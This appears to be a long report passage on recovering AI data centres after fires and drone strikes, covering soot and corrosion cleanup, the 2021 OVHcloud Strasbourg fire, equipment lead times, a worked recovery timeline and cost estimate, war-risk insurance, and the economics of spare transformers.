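Before anyone works inside a damaged data centre, engineers have to isolate every source of electricity and check that the structure will hold. Cutting the grid connection is not enough, because the generators may start by themselves and the batteries stay charged. After a drone strike, a bomb-disposal team may need to search the building first.

The next job is to dry the air. Many cables have PVC insulation, which gives off hydrogen chloride when it burns. CLM, an association for the insurance-claims industry, explains that this gas travels with the warm smoke into every unsealed space, where it combines with humidity and condenses on cold surfaces as hydrochloric acid. Firefighters' water makes the problem worse. ER Emergency, a restoration company, recommends dehumidifying the rooms and coating exposed metal with oil to slow corrosion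 until cleaning can start. The company sells this work, but its advice fits the chemistry, and renting a few dehumidifiers costs very little compared with a rack of accelerators.

Technicians then test for contamination, because acid residue is invisible until it has begun to corrode the metal. They usually take samples from surfaces and measure the chloride. Restorers often treat 10 micrograms per square centimetre as the level above which a circuit board needs cleaning. Older boards have recovered well from ten times that level, while very dense smoke in a laboratory test left more than seventy times that level. The operator can use samples from every row to decide which racks to leave alone, clean or write off.

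To clean a server, technicians take it out of the rack, remove the dry soot, wash the residue off the boards and dry them thoroughly. They may replace cheap parts, such as fans and power supplies.

The last step is to restore power in stages, first to the electrical equipment, then to a single server, a rack and a row. Copeland (2025) warns in *Restoring Fire-Damaged Electronics* that many smoke-damaged devices switch on normally and fail weeks later. This matters more for training than for most other work, because one faulty accelerator can interrupt a job running on thousands. If 10,000 salvaged accelerators each had a 1% chance of failing in the first month, the operator could expect about three failures a day, and each might send the run back to its last checkpoint. It would be safer to use salvaged machines to answer users' questions for a while.

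The insurer AXA XL advises its clients to plan this before a fire, including which cleaning methods are available nearby and which outside specialists would come. An operator that only looks for a cleaning firm after an attack on several sites may find its neighbours have already hired the good ones.

### What soot does to a circuit board

Soot can destroy a board within minutes or weaken it over months. Carbon conducts electricity, and the tracks on a modern board are very close together, so particles that settle between them can cause a short circuit. Computing specialists quoted by Meduza on the Yandex strikes expected such short circuits to burn out motherboards. In laboratory tests, though, some circuits shorted while smoke from burning cable was in the air but recovered after it cleared, and the lacquer on commercial boards protected them well against permanent failure. A board without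 power can't burn out in this way, so shutting servers down before the smoke arrives may save many of them.

Corrosion is slower and continues after the fire is out. The acid eats into contacts and connectors, and even a small amount makes failure more likely. CLM describes the pits that eventually form as irreversible, whereas ER Emergency says proper treatment can reverse corrosion. Both may be right about different stages, since a technician can remove a thin layer of corrosion but can't restore lost metal. EFI Global's *Tackling equipment losses after fire and smoke* points out that soot can also overheat equipment by blocking filters and airflow.

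The building's cooling system largely determines how far the soot travels. Where fans cool a hall with outside air, as at Yandex, they can pull in smoke even from a burning building next door. Filters catch some particles but may clog, and they do little against acidic gases. The operator has to stop the fans and close the vents at once, and then shut down the servers too, because they soon overheat without the airflow. A hall that recirculates its own air is better protected from a fire outside but will spread smoke from a fire inside.

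Liquid cooling helps because pipes carry away most of the heat, and much less air has to pass over the boards. But it doesn't seal the electronics, and many liquid-cooled racks still use fans for memory, power supplies and network cards. A blast can also crack a pipe and spray coolant over the servers, and dirt that enters an open pipe can block the narrow channels in the cold plates. Before restarting, technicians have to test the loop for leaks, flush it and analyse the fluid.

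### The fire in Strasbourg

A fire started at 00:47 on 10 March 2021 in SBG2, one of four data centres (SBG1 to SBG4) that the French cloud company OVHcloud had on one site in Strasbourg. It destroyed the five-storey building and damaged servers in the ones next to it, according to W.Media's *What was the Possible Cause of the OVHcloud Data Centre Fire*. DCD's *OVHcloud SBG2 fire report reveals water was detected near power inverters* reports that official investigators found that moisture near an inverter was high in the hour before the fire, but reached no definite conclusion about the cause.

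Firefighters needed the power off across the whole site, so the other three buildings went offline too. The site had no general cut-off switch. The electricity supplier could not disconnect it until 03:28, and the inverters were still live even then. SBG2 cooled its servers with liquid, but the building also drew in cool outside air and let warm air rise through the middle. DCD, a trade publication, reported concerns that this design had acted like a chimney. SBG3, a newer building with an updated design, was less damaged.

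OVHcloud published unusually detailed figures on the recovery. The table draws on two of its running logs, *Strasbourg datacentre* (2021) and *Fire at our Strasbourg Site* (2021).

| Date in 2021 | Days after the fire | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | 0 | 2,000 servers released from stock |
| 12 March | 2 | Containers of network and high-voltage equipment due for installation |
| 18 March | 8 | SBG3 building operational |
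| 19–22 March | 9–12 | Smoke in an SBG1 battery room delays the restart |
| 30 March | 20 | 7,817 replacement servers delivered |
| 1 April | 22 | 99% of rented physical servers in SBG3 available |
| 23 April | 44 | 14,472 replacement servers delivered; 150 salvaged ones still to reconnect |

On the day of the fire, OVHcloud's founder, Octave Klaba, planned to rebuild the electricity supplies of the three surviving buildings within one to two weeks (Channel Daily News, 2021). The company met that target in SBG3, which was operational after eight days, but needed another two weeks to bring almost all the servers back. More than 80 specialists cleaned 600 to 700 servers a day there, or about eight each, and a rack took seven hours.

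SBG1 was harder to recover. Klaba announced that the company would never restart it, and DCD reported a plan to move the servers from about 160 of its racks to SBG4 and to clean those from another 50 at OVHcloud's factory in Croix, in northern France. The factory received 1,212 servers. By 29 March it had cleaned 805 of them, but only 87 had been repaired, tested and found to work. Another 107 were still being tested. Repair and testing took longer than cleaning, so a recovery plan based on the cleaning rate alone will be too optimistic. In late March OVHcloud expected to restart the last of these servers by 8 April. On 23 April it still had 150 machines from SBG1 to reconnect and hoped to finish the following week, about three weeks late.

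The 14,046 servers that burned in SBG2 were beyond cleaning. OVHcloud replaced them quickly because it builds its own servers. It doubled the production lines at Croix and raised output from 1,500 servers a week to more than 3,000. At the old rate, replacing the losses would have taken over nine weeks, even if no other customer had received a server. At the new rate it took less than five weeks' production, and the 2,000 servers in stock covered the first few days.

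An AI company would struggle to repeat this. It could clean its racks much as OVHcloud did, although each rack holds more equipment and has liquid connections. But OVHcloud rented out most of its servers individually, so it could return each one to a customer as soon as it passed its tests. A training cluster, however, needs thousands of machines working together. OVHcloud also controlled the factory, whereas the operator of an AI site usually buys its accelerators from a company with many other customers.

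### How long new equipment takes in 2026

Lead times for power equipment have lengthened mostly because data centres, power companies and renewable-energy developers are all buying at once. Power Magazine puts the growth in US demand for substation transformers at 116% since 2019. Large transformers have the widest range of published waits:

- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) puts lead times above 12 months for most power transformers and above 24 for the largest.
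- Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) gives an average of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, for the second quarter of 2025. The figure was still circulating in August 2026.
- In S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026), the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's largest transformer maker, gives waits of up to 40 months for large units.
- Fayyaz (2026), in *24+ Month Lead Times*, reports 48 to 60 months for the largest units in Europe, but only about 12 in the Asia-Pacific region.

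These figures cover different sizes and regions, so they don't necessarily conflict. For the example site's 75 MVA units, which are much smaller than the largest transmission transformers, 12 to 30 months is a reasonable range. A buyer in Europe or North America might get a transformer sooner by ordering from Asia, although Fayyaz notes that demand in China and India limits how much factories there can export.

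*Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, has the most useful recent figures for most other equipment. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* reports a longer wait for some switchgear in North America, and Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) estimates how long a whole data centre takes to build. The table converts weeks to months. Figures marked "assumed" are planning assumptions for the example site.

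| Equipment | Order to delivery | Main cause of the delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power transformers | 12–30 months; up to 60 for the largest | Backlogs, custom design, scarce components | Rystad Energy, Wood Mackenzie, Fayyaz |
| Switchgear | 7–10 months; up to 18 for some medium-voltage units | Few suppliers and production lines | Linesight, Wood Mackenzie, McKinsey |
| Large generators | 23–24 months | AI demand, lengthy manufacture and testing | Linesight |
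| Chillers and other standard cooling | 5–10 months | Competition for production slots | Linesight |
| Liquid-cooling units | About 9 months (assumed, from modular cooling equipment) | Skilled labour, complex assembly | Linesight |
| Accelerator racks | 6–12 months (assumed) | Large buyers reserve supply in advance | – |
| Memory | Arrives with the racks (assumed) | AI demand exceeds supply | – |
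| Network switches and optics | 6–12 months (assumed) | Few makers of optical components | – |
| Building shell | About 24 months for a new data centre; 12–24 for one hall (assumed) | Clearance, design, construction | Global Data Center Hub |

The figures for computing equipment are the least certain, because the wait depends so much on who is buying. The lower figure for racks matches the six months that industry sources expected for Yandex, whose losses were mostly ordinary servers. Oleksandr Hlushchenko, a technology consultant quoted by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in October 2026, said that companies such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic book large volumes of hardware far ahead under long contracts. Smaller operators get what is left and can look for ordinary servers on the second-hand market, but Hlushchenko expected an AI supercomputer to take longer and cost more.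 Memory is so scarce that its price rose five- to sevenfold in a year, by his estimate.

Optical parts, which carry data between racks as light, depend on a few specialised materials. *Data Centers at Risk*, a report by the think tank FPRI, finds that China dominates an important part of their production, so an export ban could suddenly lengthen the wait. The report also estimates that a 100 MW AI site contains about 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel. If the example site's burned hall accounts for a quarter of the concrete and steel, the rebuild needs over 12,000 tons, after contractors have removed the wreckage.

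Forecasts differ on whether the waits will shorten. Rystad Energy expected factories to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformer capacity in 2026, and many of the suppliers that Linesight surveyed are expanding. But Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, reports that Johns Hopkins researchers expect supplies of transformers and other grid equipment to fall well behind US demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages possible by 2030. An operator would be unwise to rely on shorter waits in a recovery plan.

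### Waiting in the queue and waiting for the factory

A lead time includes both the wait for a production slot and the time to make, test and deliver the equipment. Supplier priority can shorten the wait, but it doesn't speed up manufacturing work such as winding copper.

Suppliers rarely publish queue time and manufacturing time separately, but older lead times give a rough idea of each. According to Fayyaz, buyers usually waited 7 to 14 months for a large transformer before the pandemic. If most of that was manufacturing, and manufacturing takes about as long today, then 15 to 22 months of Wood Mackenzie's 29-month average is time spent in the queue. A buyer who went straight to the front would still wait 7 to 14 months. Manufacturing may take somewhat less time than that, because factories had queues before the pandemic too.

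A buyer at the front of the queue may still face delays, because the transformer maker has to wait for its own parts. The delays usually come from high-voltage bushings, which carry the current through the transformer's casing, and tap changers, which adjust its voltage. Few companies make either, and one missing part delays the whole transformer. The US has only one producer of the special steel used in transformer cores. Fayyaz also finds that factories for the largest transformers run at only about 70% of capacity on average, which suggests that floor space is not the constraint. To be useful, priority may have to extend to the makers of bushings, tap changers and steel.

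The wait for a generator was about 60 to 70 weeks in 2024 and is now 100 to 105. The extra 30 to 45 weeks are probably mostly queueing time, since build time is unlikely to have grown that much in two years. Even without them, the wait would be more than a year.

Accelerators are different because they are standard products. An advanced chip takes several months to make, but the supplier can send a damaged site a finished rack meant for another customer, which could arrive within weeks. The same is true of many chillers and some switchgear. Transformers are harder to redirect because makers build them for a particular customer's voltages and layout, so a unit ordered for another site may not fit.

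McKinsey reports that the biggest cloud companies already reserve production slots early and pay extra for certainty about delivery. A large operator that is building several data centres to one design can sometimes also send a transformer or a row of racks from a construction site to the damaged one. This would delay the new site, but may be worthwhile if the damaged site has clean, working accelerators and no power for them.

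### Could a damaged site match Colossus?

The fastest construction on record suggests that some of these waits are avoidable. A new data centre usually takes about two years to build. The AI company xAI built its first Colossus site in Memphis in 2024 and, by its own account, installed 100,000 NVIDIA GPUs in 122 days. Training started 19 days after the first rack arrived. It then doubled the number of GPUs in another 92 days.

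xAI saved most of that time by avoiding the slow items in the table. It moved into an empty appliance factory instead of building a shell, brought in gas turbines on trailers instead of waiting for a full grid connection, and rented mobile cooling equipment. The permanent 150 MW substation came into service only in spring 2025, months after training had begun. xAI ran many of the turbines before it had air-pollution permits, and residents and environmental groups objected. The company had also already secured its GPUs, and fast construction can't make up for a lack of them.

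A damaged site has some advantages over an empty factory, since it already has a grid connection and staff who know the building, and part of it may be intact. If a hall's walls, pipes and cables have survived, a well-supplied operator might refill it in a few weeks. But a burned hall with a collapsed roof will take longer than xAI's 122 days to restore. xAI chose when to start and could line up its suppliers beforehand, whereas after a strike the operator has to make the building safe, wait for investigators and insurers, and order equipment it had not expected to need.

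Temporary power is the easiest part of xAI's method for a damaged site to copy. Mobile turbines or generators can feed the site's internal network directly, without the missing main transformers. The operator would need permits, fuel and a working connection point, and would compete for the machines with builders who want to use them as xAI did.

### The example site, month by month

The strike on the example site burned out one of its four halls, filled another with soot and destroyed two of its three main transformers. Suppose the operator can enter the site within days, orders two transformers in the first week and suffers no further attack.

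The surviving 75 MVA transformer delivers about 71 MW at a power factor of 0.95, the share of its capacity that does useful work. The site draws 1.25 MW for every megawatt of IT load, so the transformer can support about 57 MW of it. That is enough for the two clean halls, which need 50 MW. They can restart once engineers have isolated the wrecked equipment and checked the power and cooling. OVHcloud restored power to SBG3 after eight days, so restarting the example site's clean halls could plausibly take two weeks if all goes well and six if it doesn't.

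The sooty hall holds about 180 racks if each draws 140 kW, as at Microsoft's Fairwater sites. At OVHcloud's rate of seven hours a rack, four crews working 16 hours a day could clean them in about 20 days. If these denser, liquid-cooled racks took four times as long, the same crews would need 11 weeks. With another three or four weeks for repairs and testing, the hall would be ready about two to five months after the strike.

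| Step | Quick case | Slow case | IT load that can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean halls restart | Week 2 | Week 6 | 50 MW |
| Sooty hall ready | Month 2 | Month 5 | 57 MW |
| Second transformer in service | Month 13 | Month 32 | 75 MW |
| Burned hall ready | Month 16 | Month 33 | 100 MW |

The transformer dates assume a lead time of 12 to 30 months, plus one or two months for installation and testing. For the burned hall, the quick case allows two months for clearance and design, 12 for construction and two for installing and testing the racks. The slow case allows six, 24 and three months for the same steps. Switchgear, cooling and racks can all arrive during construction if the operator orders them early. In the quick case, though, if the hall's own generators burned, their replacements would not arrive until around month 23 or 24, and the hall would have to run without backup for at least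 seven months.

Until the second transformer arrives, the cleaned hall can use only 7 of the 25 MW it needs. The equipment that needs the other 18 MW, up to about 9,000 GPUs in Fairwater-type racks, would stand idle for 11 months in the quick case and 27 months in the slow one. Faster cleaning or new accelerators would not help, because the site would already have more working machines than it could power.

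The transformer therefore determines when the site can reach 75 MW. In both cases, the burned hall determines when it can reach 100 MW, but the hall is ready only slightly later than the transformer. If the hall were rebuilt quickly and the transformer came late, the hall would be finished in month 16 but might not have power until month 32. One new transformer is enough to run the whole site, since two can support 114 MW. A compatible spare, whether the operator's own or from a scheme shared among power companies, could bring 75 MW forward to the month in which the sooty hall is clean, but it would not speed up the rebuilding of the burned hall.

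In the meantime, the operator could use the idle machines by running all three halls at about three-quarters of their normal power. Limiting accelerators' power generally reduces their speed by a smaller percentage than their electricity use, so this should produce more work than leaving 18 MW switched off. Alternatively, the operator could bring in 22.5 MW of temporary generation, enough for the missing IT load and its cooling, and have 75 MW running within months.

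Both options leave the site dependent on the old transformer, which survived a strike that destroyed the units beside it. It would carry nearly its full load for a year or more, and if it failed, even the clean halls would lose their grid supply.

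## What does rebuilding cost, and who pays?

Destroying one hall and two transformers at the example site would cost its owner roughly $1.3 billion to $3.1 billion. The transformers account for about $6 million to $12 million of that, and computing hardware and lost income make up most of the rest. If the attack counts as an act of war, ordinary insurance probably won't cover any of the loss.

### What a megawatt costs

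The industry prices data centres per MW of IT load and usually counts the computing hardware separately. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* cites the latest cost guide from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, which puts construction in the US and Canada at $8.9 million to $23.3 million per MW. Much of the variation comes from location, with Silicon Valley and New York among the most expensive markets and Texas among the cheapest. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* gives an average of $14 million to $16 million per MW.

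Power infrastructure is the largest part of the construction cost, at 21%. The building and site preparation add 17%, and land adds 7%. The owner of a damaged site still has the land but has to buy replacement electrical equipment at today's prices. Between December 2021 and early 2026, prices rose 60% for switchgear, 33% for generators and 29% for transformers.

The computing hardware costs about twice as much as the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research institute estimates the cost of large AI sites, uses $38 million per MW, made up of $26 million for servers and networking and $12 million for construction. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave a total of $44 million. The older figure is higher mainly because it is per MW of server power, which leaves out the rest of the IT load. Converted to the same basis, the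 two estimates agree to within 2%.

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that networking makes up 13% of a data centre's cost, according to the technology blog Techflie (2025). On Epoch AI's total, that would be about $5 million per MW, leaving roughly $21 million for the servers, whose most expensive part is the accelerators.

### Replacements cost more than the originals

An operator replacing hardware in late 2026 will probably pay more than it did the first time. If memory was a tenth of a server's original price, a sixfold rise in memory costs, the middle of Hlushchenko's estimate, would by itself make the server 50% more expensive.

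Newer racks also cost more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), published by Investing.com, reports that in November 2025 Bernstein put the computing hardware in a rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips at $3.4 million. Bernstein's figures imply about $20 million per MW. Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, prices a rack of NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips at about $9.1 million, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Each Vera Rubin rack draws far more power, so the difference per MW is smaller, but the cost is still about $32 million per MW.

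The new racks do much more computing and the two firms may not count the same parts, so the price difference isn't purely inflation. Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat, and it applies the same $26 million whatever the hardware. But an operator can only buy what suppliers still make. Suppose the owner of the example site filled a 25 MW hall for $500 million in 2025 and insured it for that amount. Refilling it at Foxconn's price would cost about $810 million, so the owner would be $310 million short even if the insurer paid in full.

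### The bill for the example site

The table below shows the cost of the damage in millions of dollars. The low column is based on the quick recovery in the previous section, with full power after 16 months, and the high column is based on the slow recovery, with full power after 33 months.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the burned hall | 207 | 542 | 25 MW at Cushman & Wakefield's range, less 7% for land |
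| Two main transformers | 6 | 12 | $3 million or $6 million each (assumed) |
| Computing hardware for the burned hall | 650 | 810 | 25 MW at Epoch AI's or Foxconn's price |
| Ruined hardware in the sooty hall | 33 | 243 | 5% or 30% of the racks (assumed) |
| Cleaning the sooty hall | 2 | 12 | 80 specialists for 20 or 77 days, at $1,000 or $2,000 a day each (assumed) |
| Demolition and clearance | 5 | 24 | 12,000 tons at $400 or $2,000 a ton (assumed) |
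| Lost income, or rented capacity | 440 | 1,500 | 670 or 1,500 MW-months |
| **Total** | **1,343** | **3,143** | |

The assumed prices are rough, but most of them hardly affect the total. Even if cleaning cost five times the high estimate, the high total would rise by less than 2%. The share of racks that soot ruins matters much more, and nobody can know that share until technicians test the racks. Cleaning is worth trying, since the sooty hall holds at least $650 million of hardware and the work costs $12 million at most.

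Lost income is the hardest item to estimate. It depends on how many MW are out of use and for how long, so the table counts MW-months, where one MW-month is one MW out of use for one month. The example site loses about 670 MW-months between the strike and full recovery in the quick case, and 1,500 in the slow one.

One way to price each is to start from what a site must earn to cover its costs. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of owning and running a typical large US site at $8.5 million per MW, including wear on the hardware and the cost of capital. Switching the machines off saves very little of this, because electricity comes to only about $0.6 million per MW a year at the model's prices. The low case therefore counts the remaining $7.9 million per MW a year, or about $0.66 million a month.

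The high case uses a market rent. A forum post, *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), suggests that Anthropic's contract for Google's AI chips could cost about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts of total power, though the terms are private and this is only one reading of them. With the example site's overheads, that price comes to $12.5 million a year per MW of IT load, or about $1 million a month after the saving on electricity.

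Lost income and rented capacity share a line because the cost of renting replaces the lost income. An operator that rents machines elsewhere keeps its customers' payments but pays much of that money to another data centre. If it can't find machines to rent, it loses the payments and perhaps the customers too.

The high total assumes that nearly everything goes badly. It is more than four-fifths of the $3.8 billion that Epoch AI's figures imply for an entirely new 100 MW site, even though half of the example site was undamaged. Both totals somewhat overstate the lasting loss, because the owner ends up with new racks in place of partly worn ones.

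### What each month offline costs

If the whole site were idle, each month would cost $66 million to $100 million, at least five times the price of both destroyed transformers.

The comparison is fairer if it is limited to the 18 MW of clean machines that stand idle until a second transformer arrives. The lost income from these machines is $12 million to $18 million a month, at least twice the price of the transformer. Over the whole wait, the loss is about $130 million in the quick case and nearly $490 million in the slow one.

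This is also why temporary generators would be worth having. If the 22.5 MW of rented generation costs $200 to $400 per megawatt-hour, well above normal grid prices, the operator would pay $3.3 million to $6.6 million a month and recover two to five times that in income.

These estimates depend on how quickly AI hardware ages. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost rises to about $13 million per MW if the equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 million if it lasts seven. An undamaged accelerator that spends 27 months in a hall without power may have lost much of its useful life by the time it restarts.

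### When insurance pays

An ordinary property policy pays to repair or replace what a fire or flood damages. Business-interruption cover, which owners usually buy with it, pays for the income they lose while they rebuild. Tom Harper, who leads the data-centre business at the insurance broker Gallagher, says in Forbes' *AI Data Centers Are Now A Big Geopolitical Risk* that nearly all such policies exclude damage from military conflict. Business-interruption cover generally pays only if the property policy covers the damage that caused the interruption, so an exclusion in the property policy can prevent both payments.

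An accidental fire at the example site could therefore cost the owner little more than its deductible, if the policy limits were high enough. If a military strike caused the same damage, the owner could have to pay for all of it.

Owners can buy separate cover from specialist insurers for some of what the ordinary policy excludes, including terrorism, sabotage and sometimes war. These policies usually have their own limits and prices. Some governments support terrorism cover. The US scheme, set up under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act after the attacks of September 2001, shares insurers' losses from acts that the government certifies as terrorism. Live in the Future, a technology site, points out that the scheme generally covers only acts on US soil, so it would not help the owner of a data centre in Bahrain that a foreign military bombed.

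Whether an insurance claim succeeds can depend on how the attack is classified. If a former employee wrecks a transformer yard, the ordinary property policy may well pay. The owner may need terrorism cover if a militant group does it, and war cover if a foreign army does. A drone attack that nobody claims could fit any of these categories, and each insurer has a reason to prefer one that its own policy doesn't cover.

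US courts faced this question after militants of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a Pan Am jumbo jet in 1970 and blew it up in Cairo. The airline's ordinary insurers argued that their war exclusions applied. In 1974 an appeals court disagreed, partly because the group was not a government, and the insurers had to pay. That ruling came four years after the loss, longer than even the slow recovery of the example site. An operator that waits for a ruling before ordering a transformer will lose far more in income than the transformer costs.

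The dispute may be sharper when a state acts through others. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud* (2026), by McGuireWoods, a law firm that represents policyholders, warns that some insurers may refuse cyberattack claims by alleging unproven government involvement. An anonymous drone or a cut power line could lead to the same argument. The strikes on Amazon leave much less doubt about state involvement, because Iran was openly at war and its state media described them as attacks on enemy infrastructure.

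Having many insurers is also a problem for large sites. Bracewell (2026), another law firm, notes that data-centre owners often buy cover in layers, each from different companies, which complicates claims. One insurer might pay the first $100 million of a loss and another the next $200 million. If their policies define war differently, the owner could end up being paid by only one of them.

Companies that rent space or servers may have no damage to their own property, so they need contingent business-interruption cover, which pays when damage at a supplier stops their business. McGuireWoods expects disputes over how direct a supplier has to be. A shop whose payment provider rents servers from AWS might find that its policy covers a failure at the payment provider but not one at AWS. The war exclusion may apply to this cover as well.

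### Prices in the Gulf in 2026

Most published war-risk prices from the Gulf war are for ships. In June, *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026) reported premiums near record highs for the Strait of Hormuz. By September, the cost of insuring a tanker loaded at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port had tripled within weeks, according to *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle* (Saul, 2026). *Marine insurers count $2bn bill* (Sellers, 2026) found that marine insurers still sold cover throughout the conflict, at prices that reflected a war with no clear end.

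Data centres are probably harder to insure against war than ships. A shipowner can buy cover for one voyage and take another route if the price is too high, but a data centre stays within range of attack for as long as the war lasts, with far more value in one place. Even without war, cover on this scale is difficult to find. The rating agency AM Best has warned that data centres will need more cover than the property insurance market has ever experienced (Frank, 2026, *Data centers' insurance needs 'may be difficult to meet,' report says*).

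### What customers get back

An operator can pass part of its loss to customers or take on part of theirs, depending on the contract and how much it values their goodwill.

AWS was fairly generous to its customers. Corey Quinn, who writes about cloud costs, first reported in The Register that AWS was waiving all March charges in its UAE region. Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) then reported that Amazon had confirmed a waiver that also covered Bahrain. At the end of April, AWS was still suspending the relevant billing.

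The often-repeated cost of $150 million is less certain. Forbes, which credits The Register with the news of the waiver, calls the figure an estimate but doesn't say who made it. Tech Newsday repeated it in May. Quinn's summary in the newsletter Last Week in AWS gives no amount. If the figure is right, seven months without billing at the March rate would come to about $1 billion. The real loss is probably much lower, because many customers moved to other AWS regions and pay for servers there.

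Waiving a bill also doesn't cover a customer's lost sales. A payment app that spends $20,000 a month on servers might lose many times that in a day without transactions. Quinn objected that, as part of the waiver, AWS had removed the March usage records from its billing tools. A customer might have needed those records to show an insurer what it was running when the drones struck.

Yandex's force majeure clause of 11 October, the day of the third strike, disclaims liability for attacks "using drones, missiles, and other weapons", Meduza reports. Because the clause names the weapons, Yandex avoids having to argue about whether an attack was war or terrorism.

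The clause may matter more for future strikes than for the ones that prompted it. Yandex added it after the attacks on Sasovo and Kaluga, and a company can't normally rewrite a contract to cover a failure that has already happened. Yandex might still rely on general law, which often excuses events that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. But by October 2026, seven months after the strikes on Amazon, it was hard to call drone attacks on data centres unforeseeable. Other operators therefore have a reason to write such clauses before an attack, and customers have a reason to read them. A customer who accepts one is in effect insuring itself, and needs its own copies of its data and enough money to survive an outage.

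### Should governments insure data centres against war?

If private insurers won't cover war damage and the owner can't afford to rebuild, the state is the remaining candidate to pay. Israel, for example, already compensates owners for direct war damage to property from a public fund. For shipping, Recamara describes a $40 billion US reinsurance facility with backing from Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway. Reinsurance is insurance for insurers, so such a facility lets them sell more cover than they would risk on their own.

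The economic argument for a state scheme is that war can cause many losses at once. An insurer can cover thousands of buildings against fire because only a few burn each year, but a single drone campaign could damage every large data centre in a country within a week. A government can borrow against decades of future taxes to pay for the damage. It also has more influence over the risk than any insurer, since it runs the air defences and conducts foreign policy. The public also has an interest in quick repairs. Jabbour argues that AI data centres now resemble power grids and ports, so their failure harms many people who have no contract with the owner.

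However, cheap public cover would encourage companies to build in dangerous places and spend less on protection and backups. It could also transfer money from taxpayers to some of the world's richest companies. Amazon could absorb even the high total for the example site, which is less than 2% of its capital spending this year. A government fighting a war may also have little money to spare. A small Gulf state that insured several gigawatts of data centres could face a claim of tens of billions of dollars just as its oil exports stopped.

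The case for public insurance is stronger for hospitals' and banks' computing, or for smaller operators, than for the largest cloud companies. Insurance can weaken operators' incentive to protect themselves, but a government could limit this effect by covering only physical losses above a large deductible and requiring operators to keep copies of essential data elsewhere. It would also have to charge higher premiums in more exposed locations, which is politically awkward if it has been trying to attract data centres to those places.

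Even a generous scheme would mainly protect the owner's finances. Covering the full price of a transformer wouldn't get it delivered any sooner, so the services that depend on the site could stay down for just as long.

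## Is it worth keeping spare hardware in reserve?

A spare transformer for the example site is worth its cost if the operator expects to need it at least once in about 145 years. A spare hall of accelerators is worth its cost only if the operator expects to lose a hall in at least two years out of three, and even that figure rests on generous assumptions. The thresholds differ because a transformer ages slowly and costs little compared with the accelerators it powers, which lose much of their value within a few years.

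### When a spare pays for itself

An operator should hold a spare if:

**yearly chance of needing it × days of outage it saves × value of a day > yearly holding cost**

The yearly chance covers only events in which the spare would get machines running sooner. At the example site, a single transformer failure does not count, because the other two can carry the full load.

The time a spare saves is how many days sooner the machines return to service because of it. A spare for equipment that is not on the critical path saves no time, because other repairs determine the return date.

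Each day of downtime avoided is worth the income the idle machines would have earned, minus the cost of the electricity they would have used. An operator could also count the harm to its customers, or the chance of losing them permanently, which would make every spare look more worthwhile.

The cost of holding a spare includes storage, insurance, upkeep, the return the money could have earned elsewhere, and the value the spare loses as it ages. It doesn't include the purchase price, because the operator would have to buy a replacement after the damage anyway, and keeping a spare only makes that purchase earlier.

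Nobody knows the yearly chance of a drone strike, so it is more useful to solve for it:

**break-even chance = yearly holding cost ÷ (days saved × value of a day)**

The operator then only has to judge whether the real chance is above or below break-even. Under this rule, a 1% chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $1 million. But a small company that could not survive the larger loss may reasonably buy a spare even when the chance is somewhat below break-even, much as people buy fire insurance.

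### A spare transformer

After the strike, 18 MW of usable machines at the example site wait 11 months for a new transformer in the quick recovery and 27 months in the slow one.

A stored spare could remove that wait. PJM runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 US states, and its *Spare Equipment Philosophy for Bulk Electric System Facilities & Interfaces* allows several days to about two weeks for moving a spare, provided that the owner has planned the route or can get permits quickly. Installation and testing would take another month or two, so the spare would be ready at about the time the hall is clean.

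A spare transformer costs $6 million at the higher of the two prices in the rebuilding bill. Keeping it costs $900,000 a year, made up of a 10% return the owner gives up on that money, a 3% loss in the transformer's value, and 2% for storage, insurance and upkeep. The owner loses about $390,000 a day while the machines are idle, at the lower estimate of income, so saving 335 days is worth about $130 million. The spare therefore breaks even if the chance of needing it is 0.7% a year, or once in about 145 years.

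A higher price makes little difference. *Electricity Grid* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, found prices of up to $10 million for transformers of 100 MVA or more, which are larger than the example site's. At that price, the break-even chance would be about 1.2%.

The operator's alternative to the spare matters more. Suppose it could get rented generators running two months after the hall was clean, at $4 million a month more than grid power. The spare would then save two months of income and nine months of that extra cost, or about $60 million, and the break-even chance would rise to 1.5%. Running all the halls at reduced power would also make the spare less valuable. But if the strike had destroyed all three transformers, the spare would power 57 MW instead of 18 MW, and each day it saved would be worth about three times as much.

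Ordinary breakdowns alone probably do not justify a fourth transformer. Suppose each of the three has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, so that one fails in about 3% of years. If replacing it takes two years, there is about a 4% chance that another fails in the meantime. The chance of two overlapping failures is therefore roughly 0.12% a year, which is below break-even, although more machines would stand idle than after the strike. The spare mainly protects against an event that destroys several transformers at once.

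Such an event is plausible in a country at war. If a site has a 20% chance of being hit each year, and only one hit in 20 destroys the transformers but leaves machines that need them, the chance of needing the spare transformer is 1% a year. That is above break-even unless the operator can get generators quickly.

### A stored hall of accelerators

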